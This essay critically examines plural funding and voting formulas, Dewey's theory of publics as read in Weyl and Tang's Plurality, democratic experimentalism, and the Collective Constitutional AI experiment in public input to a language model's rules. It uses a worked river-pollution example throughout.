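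In the discussion below Buterin's post, one participant objected that this would hurt unconnected people who shared a concern such as climate change. A defender of the rule replied that each funding round starts afresh, and that a pair loses no more by giving $1 each to ten climate projects than by giving $10 each to one. He conceded that the rule disadvantages strong shared preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they can cooperate through social pressure or taxes. That answer is reasonable for a village, but strangers who have only read the same climate reports have no shared funds and no way to press each other to pay, so they are as prone to free riding as anyone. The rule still discounts their contributions as much as those of two siblings with the same record of giving.

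### Shared interests and shared errors

The argument about siblings concerns incentives. Weyl makes the general point that people who care about each other already overcome some of the free-rider problem, so a rule designed for selfish strangers overcorrects. His statistical argument, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns evidence, which is weaker when people make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of the four givers estimates how useful a project will be, and their errors are equally large. The variance of the sum of their errors, a standard measure of its spread, is the sum of their individual variances plus twice the covariance of each pair's errors. These pair terms are zero if the errors are independent. If every pair's errors correlate at 0.8, the average of the four estimates is only about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones. If the errors correlate at 0.8 within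 two circles of two and not at all between them, the equivalent number is about 2.2. The pair terms that add error here correspond to those that add money in quadratic funding, so discounting pairs who share a circle removes money where shared error is most likely.

The incentive argument and the statistical one often imply different discounts. Siblings who share their money may judge a project independently, while strangers who watch the same television channel may share its mistakes without caring about each other. The statistical argument also applies only to judgements. If fifty parents give money because they want a playground, they share a wish, and there is no correlated error to correct. But a funder cannot tell from a record of donations whether a gift expresses a judgement or a wish.

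### Memberships as tokens

Buterin's rule infers people's ties from their donations. In *Decentralized Society*, Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022) proposed recording them directly. People would keep "soulbound" tokens, which they could not sell or give away, in accounts called Souls. A university, employer or church would issue a token to each of its members and could later revoke it. The more tokens two supporters of a project had in common, the less their joint support would count.

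The simplest version, the cluster match, adds together the gifts of people in the same circle before taking the square root. If Abdu and Shou work together and Belle works elsewhere, their gifts *A*, *S* and *B* raise (√(*A* + *S*) + √*B*)². This is the right amount if the two colleagues act as one person. The four givers, in two circles of two, raise (√2 + √2)² = 8 tokens, since each circle counts as one person giving 2 tokens. The table compares the three kinds of discount. For Buterin's rule, it assumes that members of the same circle also fund nine other projects together.

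| Four givers of 1 token each | Cancel pair terms within circles | Buterin's rule, *M* = 10 | Cluster match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared circle | 16 | 14.9 | 16 |
| Two circles of two | 12 | 13.3 | 8 |
| One circle of four | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The same gifts from the same two circles can therefore raise between 8 and 13.3 tokens, so a designer who accepts the principle that diverse support should count for more still has a lot to decide.

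Most people belong to several circles, so the general version of the cluster match divides each gift equally among the giver's memberships. This can defeat the purpose of the discount. Suppose that each of the four givers, still in two circles of two, also belongs to a club that none of the others has joined. Half of each gift is then square-rooted separately, and the project receives (1 + 1 + 4√½)², or about 23.3 tokens, which is more than the 16 it would receive with no discount. Under the quadratic rule, dividing a gift among separate roots increases the funding, just as dividing it among separate people does.

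Another version, the offset match, weights each person using a correlation score, which measures how much their affiliations overlap with those of each other giver. In one example, Abdu shares one circle with Shou and another with Belle, while Shou also belongs to a group with no other givers. The formula counts 4/11 of Abdu's gift, 9/11 of Belle's and 10/11 of Shou's. Abdu, the only person who connects the other two, has the least influence. Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that some people might do better to donate outside such a scheme. They present all these formulas as first attempts and say the best form of the discount had not yet been studied.

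Some funders have nevertheless used a rule of this kind. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gitcoin, which distributes grants for open-source software, adopted an approach that Miller, Weyl and Erichsen advocated in 2022 and that builds on Penrose's square-root rule for delegations. Gitcoin's experience shows that such a rule can work with real donors and money, but not whether it funds better projects. Recalculating a past round under several formulas would show who gains and loses, but donors might have given differently under a different formula, and someone would still have to judge the projects independently.

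### Posts labelled by community

*Prosocial Media* applies the idea to attention instead of money. Existing platforms infer which communities their users belong to and choose posts accordingly, but they don't show users these inferences, so a user can easily mistake a small group's view for general opinion. Weyl and colleagues would label every post with the communities that accept it or argue about it. A post with wide support across a community's divisions is "bridging", and its label might read "Americans agree on". A post on one side of a lasting dispute might be labeled "Americans are debating", with a link to posts from the other side. The same post could be bridging among Republicans and divisive among Americans as a whole.

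The labels also affect what people see. For each community, a post's score is the community's interest in it multiplied by the larger of two numbers, its bridging score and its score as a representative of one side. The platform multiplies the result by the user's "devotion" to that community and by a weight that the community can pay to increase. Suppose a nurse is equally devoted to her union and her parish, and each has one post, with equal scores. Leaving aside her personal settings, each post gets half of her attention. If the parish pays to double its weight, its post gets two thirds. Poorer communities would be at a disadvantage, so Weyl and colleagues suggest that platforms subsidise groups that are just forming.

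Simpler systems of this kind already exist. Polis, a consultation tool that has helped Taiwan find compromises on contentious laws, scores a statement by multiplying its levels of support in different opinion groups. A statement with 60 per cent support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 100 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other scores 0.20, although both average 60 per cent. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, estimates where each rater stands on a political spectrum and tries to remove the effect of that position from the ratings. Both systems work with a single conversation or dividing line at a time, whereas the one proposed in *Prosocial Media* is meant to handle many overlapping communities.

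Weyl and colleagues describe their design as speculative and untested. They don't know whether software can detect communities accurately enough, or whether communities will pay for posts that bring their members together. They suggest that political platforms start by showing the labels to some users and checking whether those users form more accurate ideas of what other groups think. That would be a fair test of the labels, but it wouldn't test the payments, which could be harder to get right.

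### Recorded circles and lived ones

*Prosocial Media* represents society as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of people, and credits the idea to Simmel. A hypergraph is closer to his theory than a web of friendships or Buterin's pairwise rule, because it records whole groups and not only ties between two people. But the paper also counts every overlap between communities as a community, so Sikhs who live in Boston would form one even if they had never met. In Simmel's theory, an overlap marks a person's position, and it becomes a circle only when the people in it begin to associate with each other. The design partly allows for this, since a community becomes active only if somebody represents it and enough members agree to join.

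The rules also need numbers that Simmel never supplied. *Decentralized Society* provisionally gives every affiliation equal weight, so a tennis club counts as much as a church. *Prosocial Media* assigns each person degrees of standing in a community and devotion to it, but leaves open how to put standing on a common scale. People's attachments also change faster than records do. A woman may stay on the parish roll for years after she stops believing, and she may vote the way she does because of a friendship that began last week.

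Weyl and colleagues present only one side of Simmel's view of inner conflict. They attribute to him the idea that inner division alienates people, and they assume that users will value posts that help them feel more coherent. But Simmel also thought that inner conflict can strengthen a personality, so a feed designed to reconcile a person's circles might remove some conflicts that would benefit them.

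The discount has very little to do with Simmel. His chapter on social circles does not argue that a proposal deserves more weight when its supporters come from different circles. That argument comes from statistics and economics. *Prosocial Media* names a more closely related idea from Lewis Coser and others, that cross-cutting divisions can reduce conflict because opponents on one issue are allies on another. But that theory is about social peace and does not specify how many tokens a pair of donors should receive.

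The method for recovering a lost account in *Decentralized Society* is better evidence of Simmel's influence. It would take a random sample of the owner's communities and require consent from members of most of them, so no single group could restore the account or seize it. This uses the fact that hardly anybody else belongs to the same combination of circles. It also gives people more to lose by leaving a circle, and it protects people with few memberships least. For the discount, the paper turns to Ostrom. It credits her with the view that the main problem is to help connected but imperfectly cooperative people work together across their differences, but cites no particular work of hers for this.

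### Hidden ties and privacy

A discount on shared membership works like a tax on close relationships, so it would give people a reason to hide them, as Weyl recognized in 2022. He argued that a good system would also give people a reason to declare their ties, and compared this to a Harberger tax, under which owners set a price at which they must sell their property and pay tax on that price. Owners who set it too high pay too much tax, and those who set it too low may lose the property. Similarly, people who hid a membership would give up their influence within that group. He added that white men seldom try to pass as Black women to benefit from affirmative action.

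The comparison is weak, because changing how everyone sees you is much harder than leaving a token off a record. A union member can keep her standing among colleagues who know her and still omit the union when she votes on a city budget. Three months later, *Decentralized Society* called it naive to assume that the two incentives would always cancel out. It noted that a group could issue private tokens and persuade its members to keep them secret in wider decisions. Conversely, dishonest conferences could take bribes to issue proof of attendance to people who wanted to look well connected.

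Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest several defences. The system could rely on groups whose members meet regularly, or ask people at an event to vouch for each other so that a cheat would have to bribe many of them. A state could require every voter to hold a token from a county and a town. They also suggest rewarding people who expose collusion, but warn that this might encourage false accusations.

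Privacy makes the problem harder. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so someone can use one to show that she is an adult citizen without giving her name. This works well when people want to prove something, but a discount requires them to disclose ties that reduce their influence and to show that they have left none out. Ohlhaver and colleagues propose that software could force people to include unwelcome tokens in their proofs and reveal a gap if any were missing. That might work for an unpaid loan, but no software can detect a missing token for a friendship or a secret society if none was ever issued.

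Weyl had also written that no single body should be able to see everyone's relationships. *Prosocial Media* concentrates on a version in which the platform is a trusted third party that sees the data, sorts people into communities and publishes only totals. It briefly considers an alternative in which communities exchange totals with each other, which would offer more privacy but probably work less well. It also argues that hidden affiliations would do little harm to the results unless they affected the divisions between groups. But those are the affiliations people have the strongest reasons to hide, for example if they are organizing a union at a hostile company or are gay and belong to a conservative church.

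Buterin's pairwise rule is the least intrusive of these designs because it uses only donation records, but it still depends on knowing which accounts belong to different people. A group of *N* colluding accounts can extract at most *M*(*N*² − *N*) tokens. With *M* at 10, two accounts can take at most 20 tokens, but a hundred fake accounts could take up to 99,000 if the pot were large enough. Two conspirators can also avoid the discount by persuading different sets of strangers to fund their sham projects and never both giving to the same one. A sponsor can limit fake accounts by checking identities, but then has to collect some of the personal records that the rule would otherwise make unnecessary.

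## Dewey's publics and the Plurality book's account of democracy

A voting or funding rule needs a list of the people who may take part, and a formula that rewards support from different circles does not supply one. If a city votes on a new airport, people in the next county who live under the flight path have no say, however carefully the city weights the votes it counts. Weyl and Tang turn to John Dewey for an account of who belongs on the list. In *The public and its problems*, Dewey (1927) asked a broader question about how people with a common stake in something become aware of it and then manage to act on it.

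### From private acts to officials

Dewey based his account of the state on the consequences of people's acts. He thought that political theorists had been wrong to search for a force that produces the state, such as a social instinct, a contract or a general will, and that they had no way of checking their answers. Some consequences of an act affect only the people who take part in it, while others affect people who had no part in it. A conversation that matters only to the two people having it is private, but it is of public concern if they are merchants planning to corner a market. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the act is selfish. A grocer who works for profit acts privately while supplying the neighbourhood with food, and a government that starts a war acts publicly even though it may ruin the country.

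For Dewey, the people outside a transaction form a public when its consequences for them seem serious enough to need looking after. Because they are not party to the transaction, they need officials, such as judges, inspectors or legislators, to control it for them. Dewey calls a public with officials a state, and he uses the word for anything that does this job. He also insists that only individuals act, and remarks that socialists who want to take industry out of private hands forget that the public has no hands except those of individuals.

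One of Dewey's examples is the blood feud. An injury was once a matter between two men, and the victim could take whatever revenge he liked. But relatives on both sides joined in, and the quarrel could entangle families for generations. When people recognized the harm, they formed a public and set up ways to settle quarrels before they spread. Matters can also pass out of public control. Worship was a public matter while people believed that impiety brought famine or defeat on the city, and it became private when they came to believe that worship affected only the worshipper.

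Dewey admits that his definition of a public depends on a vague idea, the importance of the consequences. Consequences matter more if they reach far in space or time, if they are settled and recurrent, and if nobody can repair them. He thinks no formula can fix where private business ends, so each society has to find the line by trial and redraw it when conditions change.

### A river and three towns

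Weyl and Tang mention river pollution among the problems industry created. Dewey's book does not discuss it, but it fits his theory well. Suppose a dye works stands beside a river at Upton, and the towns of Midford and Lowbridge draw their drinking water downstream.

The works buys dye, hires workers and sells cloth, and everyone in these transactions has agreed to them. It also saves £50,000 a year by emptying its vats into the river. Downstream, 4,000 people each pay £20 a year more for clean water, or £80,000 altogether. Dewey would call these people a public, because they bear the harm from transactions they had no part in. The harm is larger than the saving, but no single resident has enough at stake to take the works to court. Upton's council answers to voters who benefit from the works, and the other two councils have no authority in Upton.

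At first the people downstream don't know they have anything in common. They notice that the fish have gone and the water bill has risen, and some blame the weather. Dewey describes such consequences as "felt rather than perceived", and people in this position cannot organize. Then a chemist takes samples above and below the works, a newspaper prints the results, and residents of the two towns learn that they have the same problem with the same cause.

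They campaign for a river board, and the national legislature sets one up, with power to inspect factories in all three towns and limit what they discharge. The public now has officials. Dewey compares laws to the banks of a stream, which direct the current without giving it orders. The board likewise lets the works keep dyeing cloth within limits everybody can predict.

Twenty years later the dye works has closed, and the river's main trouble is fertilizer from farms in the hills. The people it harms are a new public, but the farms lie outside the board's boundary. The board still has a budget, a staff and a legal claim to be the river's guardian, so any rival would have to fight it. Dewey thought that new technology regularly leaves people in this position. Inventions change who affects whom, while political institutions carry on under their own momentum and their officials hold on to power.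 A new public therefore has to break the existing political institutions, which are also the regular means of making changes. He thought this explained why states so often change only by revolution.

### Too many publics

Dewey doubted that anyone could trace the causes of much of what happened to Americans in the 1920s the way a chemist can trace the trouble in a small river. During the First World War, American farmers heard constant appeals to grow more food and saw prices rise, so they borrowed money to expand. After the war, impoverished countries could not afford the farmers' crops and prices fell, but the farmers still had their mortgages. They had suffered the consequences of decisions on several continents, which they could no more control than the climate.

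Dewey argued that modern society has "too many publics", which overlap and have little to hold them together. A farmer who pays high railway rates also pays more for his tools because of the tariff, so he belongs to at least two publics, while his work and entertainment such as the cinema compete for his attention. Weyl and Tang read Dewey mainly as an advocate of forming new publics, but he also wanted existing publics to integrate. Making it easier to form new publics without integrating them would worsen the problem he described.

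Dewey's remedy was communication. Railways and the telegraph had produced what he called the Great Society, in which strangers depend on each other without knowing it. It could become a Great Community only if they saw how their actions affected each other and could talk about it. That required freedom to investigate society and publish the results. Investigators also had to work continuously, because a study that arrives years late is of interest only to historians. Presenting their findings required art, since few people would read a newspaper that was a daily edition of a sociology journal. Dewey argued that an organized democratic public was impossible without these conditions, but he did not predict that they would be met.

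Dewey therefore put political machinery second. He thought it "somewhat futile" to consider what machinery would suit a public before these conditions existed, which makes it awkward to cite him in support of a voting formula. He valued majority rule for the discussion that has to come before a vote, and quoted the politician Samuel Tilden's view that how a majority forms matters more than the majority itself. Quadratic voting could meet that standard if people in the three towns listened to each other before they spent their credits, but the formula doesn't require them to.

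### "Emergent publics" and the "relevant public"

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang report that Dewey called new publics "emergent publics". The phrase does not appear in Dewey's book, which their note cites without a page number. Dewey writes of a "new" or "inchoate" public, and when he speaks of the public emerging, he means that it should come out of its eclipse. "Emergent" is a tolerable label for his idea about technology, but it suggests that publics form by themselves, while "inchoate" describes people who already suffer the consequences and cannot yet organize.

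The phrase "relevant public" is not Dewey's either, and it matters more because it changes his idea in two ways. According to Weyl and Tang, true democracy requires that the people "whose lives are actually shaped by the phenomenon in question" should manage it. Dewey's public includes only people affected by indirect consequences and acts through officials, whereas theirs includes everyone with a stake and makes the decisions itself.

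The difference could decide whether the river stays polluted. Suppose 5,000 people in Upton depend on the dye works for their living. If everyone whose life the pollution shapes has one vote, Upton can outvote the 4,000 people downstream and keep the pollution. If only the people downstream vote, they can close the works to save £20 a year each. Dewey's definition leads to neither result, because it identifies whose interests officials must protect and does not specify who votes.

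Weyl and Tang have some support in Dewey's text. Dewey held that a government cannot serve its community unless the community helps to choose the governors and determine their policies. He also defined democracy, from the individual's standpoint, as having a responsible share in directing the groups one belongs to. But he did not conclude that each problem should have its own self-governing electorate, so that rule needs a separate argument.

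They would also have to deal with mistaken beliefs. A city whose people sincerely blamed a famine on unbelievers would count as a public by Dewey's test. He accepts that, given such a belief, persecution is as justifiable as punishing any crime. Somebody therefore has to check whether the supposed consequences are real before deciding who belongs to the relevant public, and people may disagree about who should do the checking.

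### Mirrors and experts

*Plurality* calls the people who make a new public aware of itself "mirrors". A mirror notices a new form of interdependence and explains it through words and actions, so that those involved can govern it. The mirror's role then fades. The main example is George Washington, who helped Americans see themselves as a nation and went home to Mount Vernon after his term in office. Weyl and Tang also mention union leaders, the founders of rural electricity cooperatives and the founders of the United Nations. They say Dewey gave this role to people he called "social science experts".

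Dewey's book does not contain that term, and his experts have a much narrower job. Dewey wanted them to show their skill in "discovering and making known the facts", not in framing policies or carrying them out. Other people don't need to be able to do the research, as long as they can judge how its results bear on their common concerns. Dewey compares them to the person who wears a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He expected experts who ruled as a separate class to lose touch with the public and develop private interests.

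The chemist on the river is an expert in Dewey's sense. If she also leads the campaign, drafts the river board's charter and becomes its first chair, she is a mirror in Weyl and Tang's sense, and she has a stake in how people understand the problem. A new board may need someone like that to get started. But Dewey's case for relying on experts depends on separating research from governing, so it does not support giving one person both roles.

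Washington is also an unfortunate example because he was a general. Dewey complained that even nominally democratic states treat a winning general as if he had a divine appointment to political office, although the two jobs need different talents. Dewey also did not expect people with power to give it up. Weyl and Tang open their chapter with a passage in which he describes officials who keep their power as the public that created it passes away. Washington's retirement is famous partly because it was unusual, so a designer who relies on mirrors would need fixed terms or some other rule that makes them leave office.

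Even a willing departure could cause trouble, because Dewey thought sound public opinion needs continuous inquiry. If the chemist goes home once the board exists, perhaps nobody will notice when the works changes its dyes. The artist is the closest thing to a mirror in Dewey's book. Dewey calls artists the real purveyors of news because they make people feel the importance of things they would otherwise pass over, which a novelist can do without holding any office.

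### The exchange with Lippmann

Dewey wrote about experts partly in response to Walter Lippmann. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann argued that people act on simplified pictures of a world they cannot observe, and proposed that organized experts supply officials with better information. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he limited the public's role to occasional intervention, mostly by backing one side in disputes it could not follow in detail.

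Weyl and Tang write in *Plurality* that Dewey's views emerged from "a series of debates he held" with Lippmann. Their exchange in print was mostly one-sided. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books in the *New Republic* and expanded lectures he gave at Kenyon College in January 1926 into his own book. Lippmann did not publish a reply to it. Michael Schudson, a sociologist who studies journalism, argued in 2008 that scholars of the 1980s and 1990s invented the "Lippmann–Dewey debate" and made Lippmann into an opponent of democracy. Sue Curry Jansen made a similar case in *Phantom Conflict* (2009) and traced the story largely to the communication scholar James Carey.

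Weyl and Tang are right that Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's criticism and tried to save democracy from it. Dewey's own words fit this account better than the one that treats the two men as opponents. In a note, Dewey acknowledges a debt to both of Lippmann's books for ideas in his "entire discussion", even where he reaches different conclusions. He also takes from Lippmann the criticism of the "omni-competent" individual, the imaginary citizen who can judge every public question.

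Their claim that Lippmann was a technocrat is weaker. As Schudson points out, Lippmann wanted experts to inform decision-makers but stay separate from them, which is close to Dewey's own division of labour. The two differed more about whom the experts should inform. Lippmann chiefly meant officials, while Dewey wanted the findings to reach everyone because he thought people who lacked the facts had never had a fair chance to show how well they could judge.

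### Groups without special standing

Dewey's description of society closely resembles the one in *Plurality*. He saw only gangs, clubs, churches, firms, families and countless other associations that overlap indefinitely, rather than a single thing called society. He criticized both philosophers who treated the state as a higher whole and those who reduced society to separate individuals. Weyl and Tang call the combination of these two views monist atomism, so they have good reason to claim him as an ally against it.

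Dewey acknowledged that his theory had "obvious points of contact" with those of the political pluralists of his time, such as Harold Laski in England, but he disagreed with their conclusion. They wanted to limit the authority of the state in favour of churches, trade unions and other associations. For Dewey, the existence of many groups, "good, bad and indifferent", was simply a fact, and it did not limit what the state may do or reduce it to an umpire between groups. He held that a church or a union has no more inherent sanctity than the state. Its value depends on its consequences, and the public interest may sometimes require a large reconstruction within it.

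This conflicts with a strong reading of two of Weyl's principles, recognition and subsidiarity. Dewey could have accepted both as policies that usually have good results, but not as rights that groups hold in advance. If the union at the dye works kept immigrants out, Weyl's condition that groups must answer to their members would not help the immigrants, because they are not members. For Dewey, they are a public with a claim to regulate the union.

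Dewey also distinguished better groups from worse ones. A robber band may serve a common interest of its members and let them use some of their powers, but it has to isolate itself from other groups, so its members miss the ways they could have developed through those groups. A good citizen's family, work and associations enrich each other. Weyl's preference for cooperation across difference is close to this ideal. But a formula that gives extra weight to support from unconnected groups would count the robber band's isolation as independence, and so reward what Dewey objected to, unless it included his test or something like it.

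### The neighbourhood

At the end of his book, Dewey argues that the public cannot find itself unless local community life recovers. "Democracy must begin at home," he writes, "and its home is the neighborly community." Print can spread facts, but he thought people make them their own only by talking face to face. He was wary even of plans to organize politics by occupation instead of territory, because he thought ties at work last only if they grow out of direct contact.

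Weyl and Tang leave this out of their account of Dewey, which makes his work easier to use in their argument. In *Plurality*, people all over the world who share a problem and meet only online look like a promising public, but Dewey would have expected their attachments to be weak. In the river valley, Midford's residents can talk in the street, but few of them know anybody in Lowbridge. Dewey would not necessarily have objected to a website that put the two towns in touch, because he hoped that distant connections would enrich local life and keep it from going stale. But he denied that they could replace it. He based this claim about how people form attachments on reflection rather than systematic evidence. Online groups may do as well as local ones, but Dewey's work doesn't support that view.

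### Talisse's objection

Dewey held that democracy must affect "all modes of human association", including the family, school, industry and religion, and called it "the idea of community life itself". In *A Pragmatist Philosophy of Democracy* (2007), the philosopher Robert Talisse objects that this ideal is a poor basis for a society of many groups. He starts from what John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: where people are free to think, reasonable people come to hold incompatible views about how to live, and only force could make them agree. Because the state uses force, he argues, it should be able to justify its basic institutions to all of them. Deweyan democracy rests on the view that people flourish by growing through shared activity, a view that some citizens reasonably reject. Talisse concludes that a state that tried to realize this ideal would be oppressive.

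A convent whose members have vowed obedience to a superior and live apart from the world falls short of the standard Dewey applied to the robber band, because isolation keeps the nuns from becoming what they might have become elsewhere. The nuns may answer that obedience and seclusion make their lives good. A state that designed its schools and laws to promote Dewey's ideal would be taking sides against them.

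Philosophers including Shane Ralston and Joshua Forstenzer have defended Dewey. One common reply is that growth has no fixed content, so it leaves people free to live in very different ways. Dewey's book gives this some support, because he wanted educators to stop shaping children towards a goal fixed in advance and criticized both reformers and conservatives for doing so. But parents who want to raise a child in a settled faith may see open-ended growth as a rival ideal, so the reply does not fully answer Talisse.

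Talisse's own alternative, which follows the philosopher Charles Peirce, bases democracy on norms that he thinks everybody accepts simply by holding beliefs, such as a willingness to answer to reasons and evidence. J. Caleb Clanton and Andrew Forcehimes replied that this view is open to the same objection he raised against Dewey. If they are right, the objection applies to many justifications of democracy and counts less against Dewey in particular.

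The objection also barely affects the part of Dewey's theory that Weyl and Tang need most. A board that keeps the river clean for nuns and atheists alike does not need a theory of the good life. Dewey himself thought that friendship, religion and art are usually no business of the state. One can accept his account of publics without his wider ideal, although people's ideals will still affect which consequences they regard as serious. In *Plurality*, however, Weyl and Tang conclude that "true democracy must be ⿻ and constantly evolving". A community that wants above all to preserve a tradition could reasonably reject that, and Weyl's principle of neutrality gives it grounds to complain.

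### Publics and political conflict

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han also make publics central to democracy, but they pay more attention to conflict. In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), they discuss research on how machine learning might improve or even replace the institutions that aggregate people's opinions and beliefs. They argue that this research relies on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. A machine learning program might, for example, collect opinions from everyone in the river valley and calculate a compromise. It would take those opinions as given, whereas for Dewey much of the difficulty is how people who suffer the same harm come to have an opinion about it at all.

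Some AI laboratories have funded research that defines democracy in terms of deliberation and sortition, the selection of citizens by lot. *AI and Democratic Publics* says this work offers important insights into deliberation but is limited as a complete model of democracy. Farrell and Han give the example of France, where President Emmanuel Macron set up deliberative assemblies. The best known brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020 to propose climate measures. Deliberating well did not give the members the power to get their proposals adopted, and the government later dropped or weakened many of them.

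Farrell is blunter in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a Programmable Mutter post about the essay. He writes that, crudely put, many people in AI would prefer a democracy that "gets rid of the politics". He wants more attention to how existing AI affects people's understanding of politics. This is close to Dewey's concern with whether the available means of communication help people see what is happening to them.

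Farrell and Han also include the conflict over power that Weyl and Tang's account of mirrors largely leaves out. In *Plurality*, once a new public is "understood, recognized, and empowered", the mirror can withdraw. Weyl and Tang do not explain who empowers it, or why the people who already hold power would agree. Dewey objected to government by experts partly because its advocates ignored the forces that "have to be composed and resolved" before technical work can begin. On the river, those forces include the owners of the dye works, its employees, Upton's council and the people downstream. A chemist can show all of them where the pollution comes from, but the people downstream still have to win enough support in the legislature to get their river board.

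## Democratic experimentalism and public participation in setting rules for AI

The river board set up by the people downstream has to choose rules without knowing how well they will work. Dewey thought every government was in this position. In *The Public and Its Problems* he asked officials to treat policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed". Later writers turned this advice into a procedure, which gives a fairly exact way to judge recent attempts to involve the public in setting rules for AI.

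### Policies as hypotheses

A river board might ban fertilizer within ten metres of the water, expecting this to cut pollution by a third. For Dewey, the rule is an experiment only if somebody keeps measuring the pollution and the board is ready to change the rule when the results disappoint. He thought political doctrines hindered such experiments, because a convinced individualist or collectivist already has a general answer and sees no reason to find out what a particular river needs.

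Knowledge about people can change the behaviour it describes. If farmers read a published finding that they spread fertilizer just before rain, some of them will stop. The discovery of what causes malaria led people to drain swamps, but it did not change the cause. Dewey therefore compared the laws of social life to those of engineering, which people use to work out what to do if they want a certain result. He did not mean that society should be run like a laboratory, and he expected people to go on disagreeing about which policy to try, but with fewer opinions based on no evidence.

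Dewey was less patient with debate in *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935), written during the Depression. He wrote that discussion brings "sore spots" to light but is a weak way to produce comprehensive plans. Natural scientists had once hoped to discover the laws of nature by comparing the ideas they already had, and he argued that politicians still worked this way after scientists had turned to observation guided by hypotheses. In the article "Intelligence and Power" (1934), he concluded from physical science that action is a necessary part of intelligence. On this view, a board can't finish thinking about fertilizer by debating it, even for ten years, without trying anything.

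One objection was that experiments work on physical nature because atoms have no conflicting interests. Dewey replied that without such conflicts there would be no social problems to solve. He thought democracy should bring the conflicting claims into the open, where people can judge them by wider interests than those of either side. He gave the example of arms manufacturers, whose interests clash with those of most other people. His reply explains how the public might learn about the harm the manufacturers do to it, but not why the manufacturers would give way.

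### Dorf and Sabel's cycle

Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, proposed institutions that would govern in this way. Michael Dorf is a constitutional lawyer and Charles Sabel a social scientist. They made the phrase "democratic experimentalism" well known but did not coin it. Unger (1996), in *What should legal analysis become?*, had already used it as a heading, and Dorf and Sabel include the philosopher Roberto Unger among the people they thank. Unger opposed the belief that democracy and the market each have one natural form. Dorf and Sabel gave the phrase a more definite meaning, which amounts to a cycle of five steps:

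1. A national body sets broad goals and pays for local attempts to reach them.
2. Local bodies choose their own methods.
3. In return for this freedom, they publish their aims, their measures of progress and their results.
4. Everyone compares the results, including citizens who want to know why the next county is doing better.
5. Local bodies change their methods, and the centre revises its standards and sometimes the goals.

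Suppose the legislature tells every river board to bring nitrate in drinking water below 50 milligrams per litre. Three boards start at 60. One pays farmers to leave strips of grass along the bank and gets down to 48, at a cost of £2 per resident. Another restricts the dates for spreading fertilizer and reaches 45 for £1 per resident. The third builds a treatment plant and reaches 40 for £9. The first board now has to explain why it shouldn't copy the second, and it may have a good reason, such as steeper hills. On the third river, anglers report that the tap water is clean but the fish are still dying, because the plant treats the water only after it has left the river. The national agency then adds the health of the river to its goals, which nobody had asked for at the start.

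Dorf and Sabel draw on the pragmatist philosophers, chiefly Peirce, Dewey and George Herbert Mead, for the idea that goals change as people pursue them. They credit Dewey with seeing democracy as a way to identify and correct the unintended consequences of private dealings. But they say the immediate prompt for their design was practices in private firms, inspired by Japanese manufacturers. In benchmarking, for example, a firm surveys its rivals' products and methods to find better ones to copy and eventually surpass.

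Dorf and Sabel also give ordinary citizens a larger role than "consultation" implies. Bus passengers know before the operator does which stops have become dangerous, and police need residents to tell them where rival gangs cross paths on the way to school. Courts would check that experiments stayed within the law and respected individual rights, using the record of what other places had achieved. They admit that the local council at the centre of their design was "nowhere fully established", although they find parts of it in Chicago's community policing and elsewhere. Sabel and Simon's later *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* describes the same combination of wide local discretion and central measurement, intended to produce continuous learning and the revision of standards.

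The cycle's measurements have obvious weaknesses. Rivers differ, so comparing them is much less reliable than running a controlled trial. A board may also work to improve the published number and neglect everything else. Dorf and Sabel propose to keep revising the measures, but a board that controls the revision can choose a measure that makes it look good. Much therefore depends on who sets the question, who can change the outcome, and whether disappointing results lead to any action.

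### Collective Constitutional AI

In October 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, announced an early attempt to let members of the public write rules for a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot). The attempt built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's existing training method, in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model generates criticisms of its own answers based on these principles, then rewrites the answers. In a further stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that outsiders can more easily understand and debate a written list than the choices of paid raters, which other methods rely on.

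For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population in age, income and region. Using Polis, the consultation tool known from Taiwan, the participants contributed more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers removed unsuitable and repeated statements, selected those with broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two answers. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

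The team then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. The test measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when, for instance, it is asked which of two people did something and the text doesn't specify. On contentious subjects, the public model tended to recast the question in positive terms rather than refuse to answer.

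These results show that a company can use public input without making its model worse by the usual measures, but they give much less evidence about whether the participants got what they asked for. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, earlier research had not investigated how far a model follows any particular principle. *C3AI* also cites evidence that training on a few very general principles, such as doing what is good for humanity, already produces a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles help to steer finer details. The two models may therefore have scored alike because these tests barely detect most of the differences between the constitutions.

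Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the question and supplied some opening statements to vote on. Participants could influence the constitution but didn't control its final wording. Huang and colleagues record that the four people who designed the study also turned the public's statements into principles. Somebody had to do this, since 1,000 people can't edit a document together, but the participants had no way to object if the new wording changed their meaning. They also didn't decide whether anyone would use the model.

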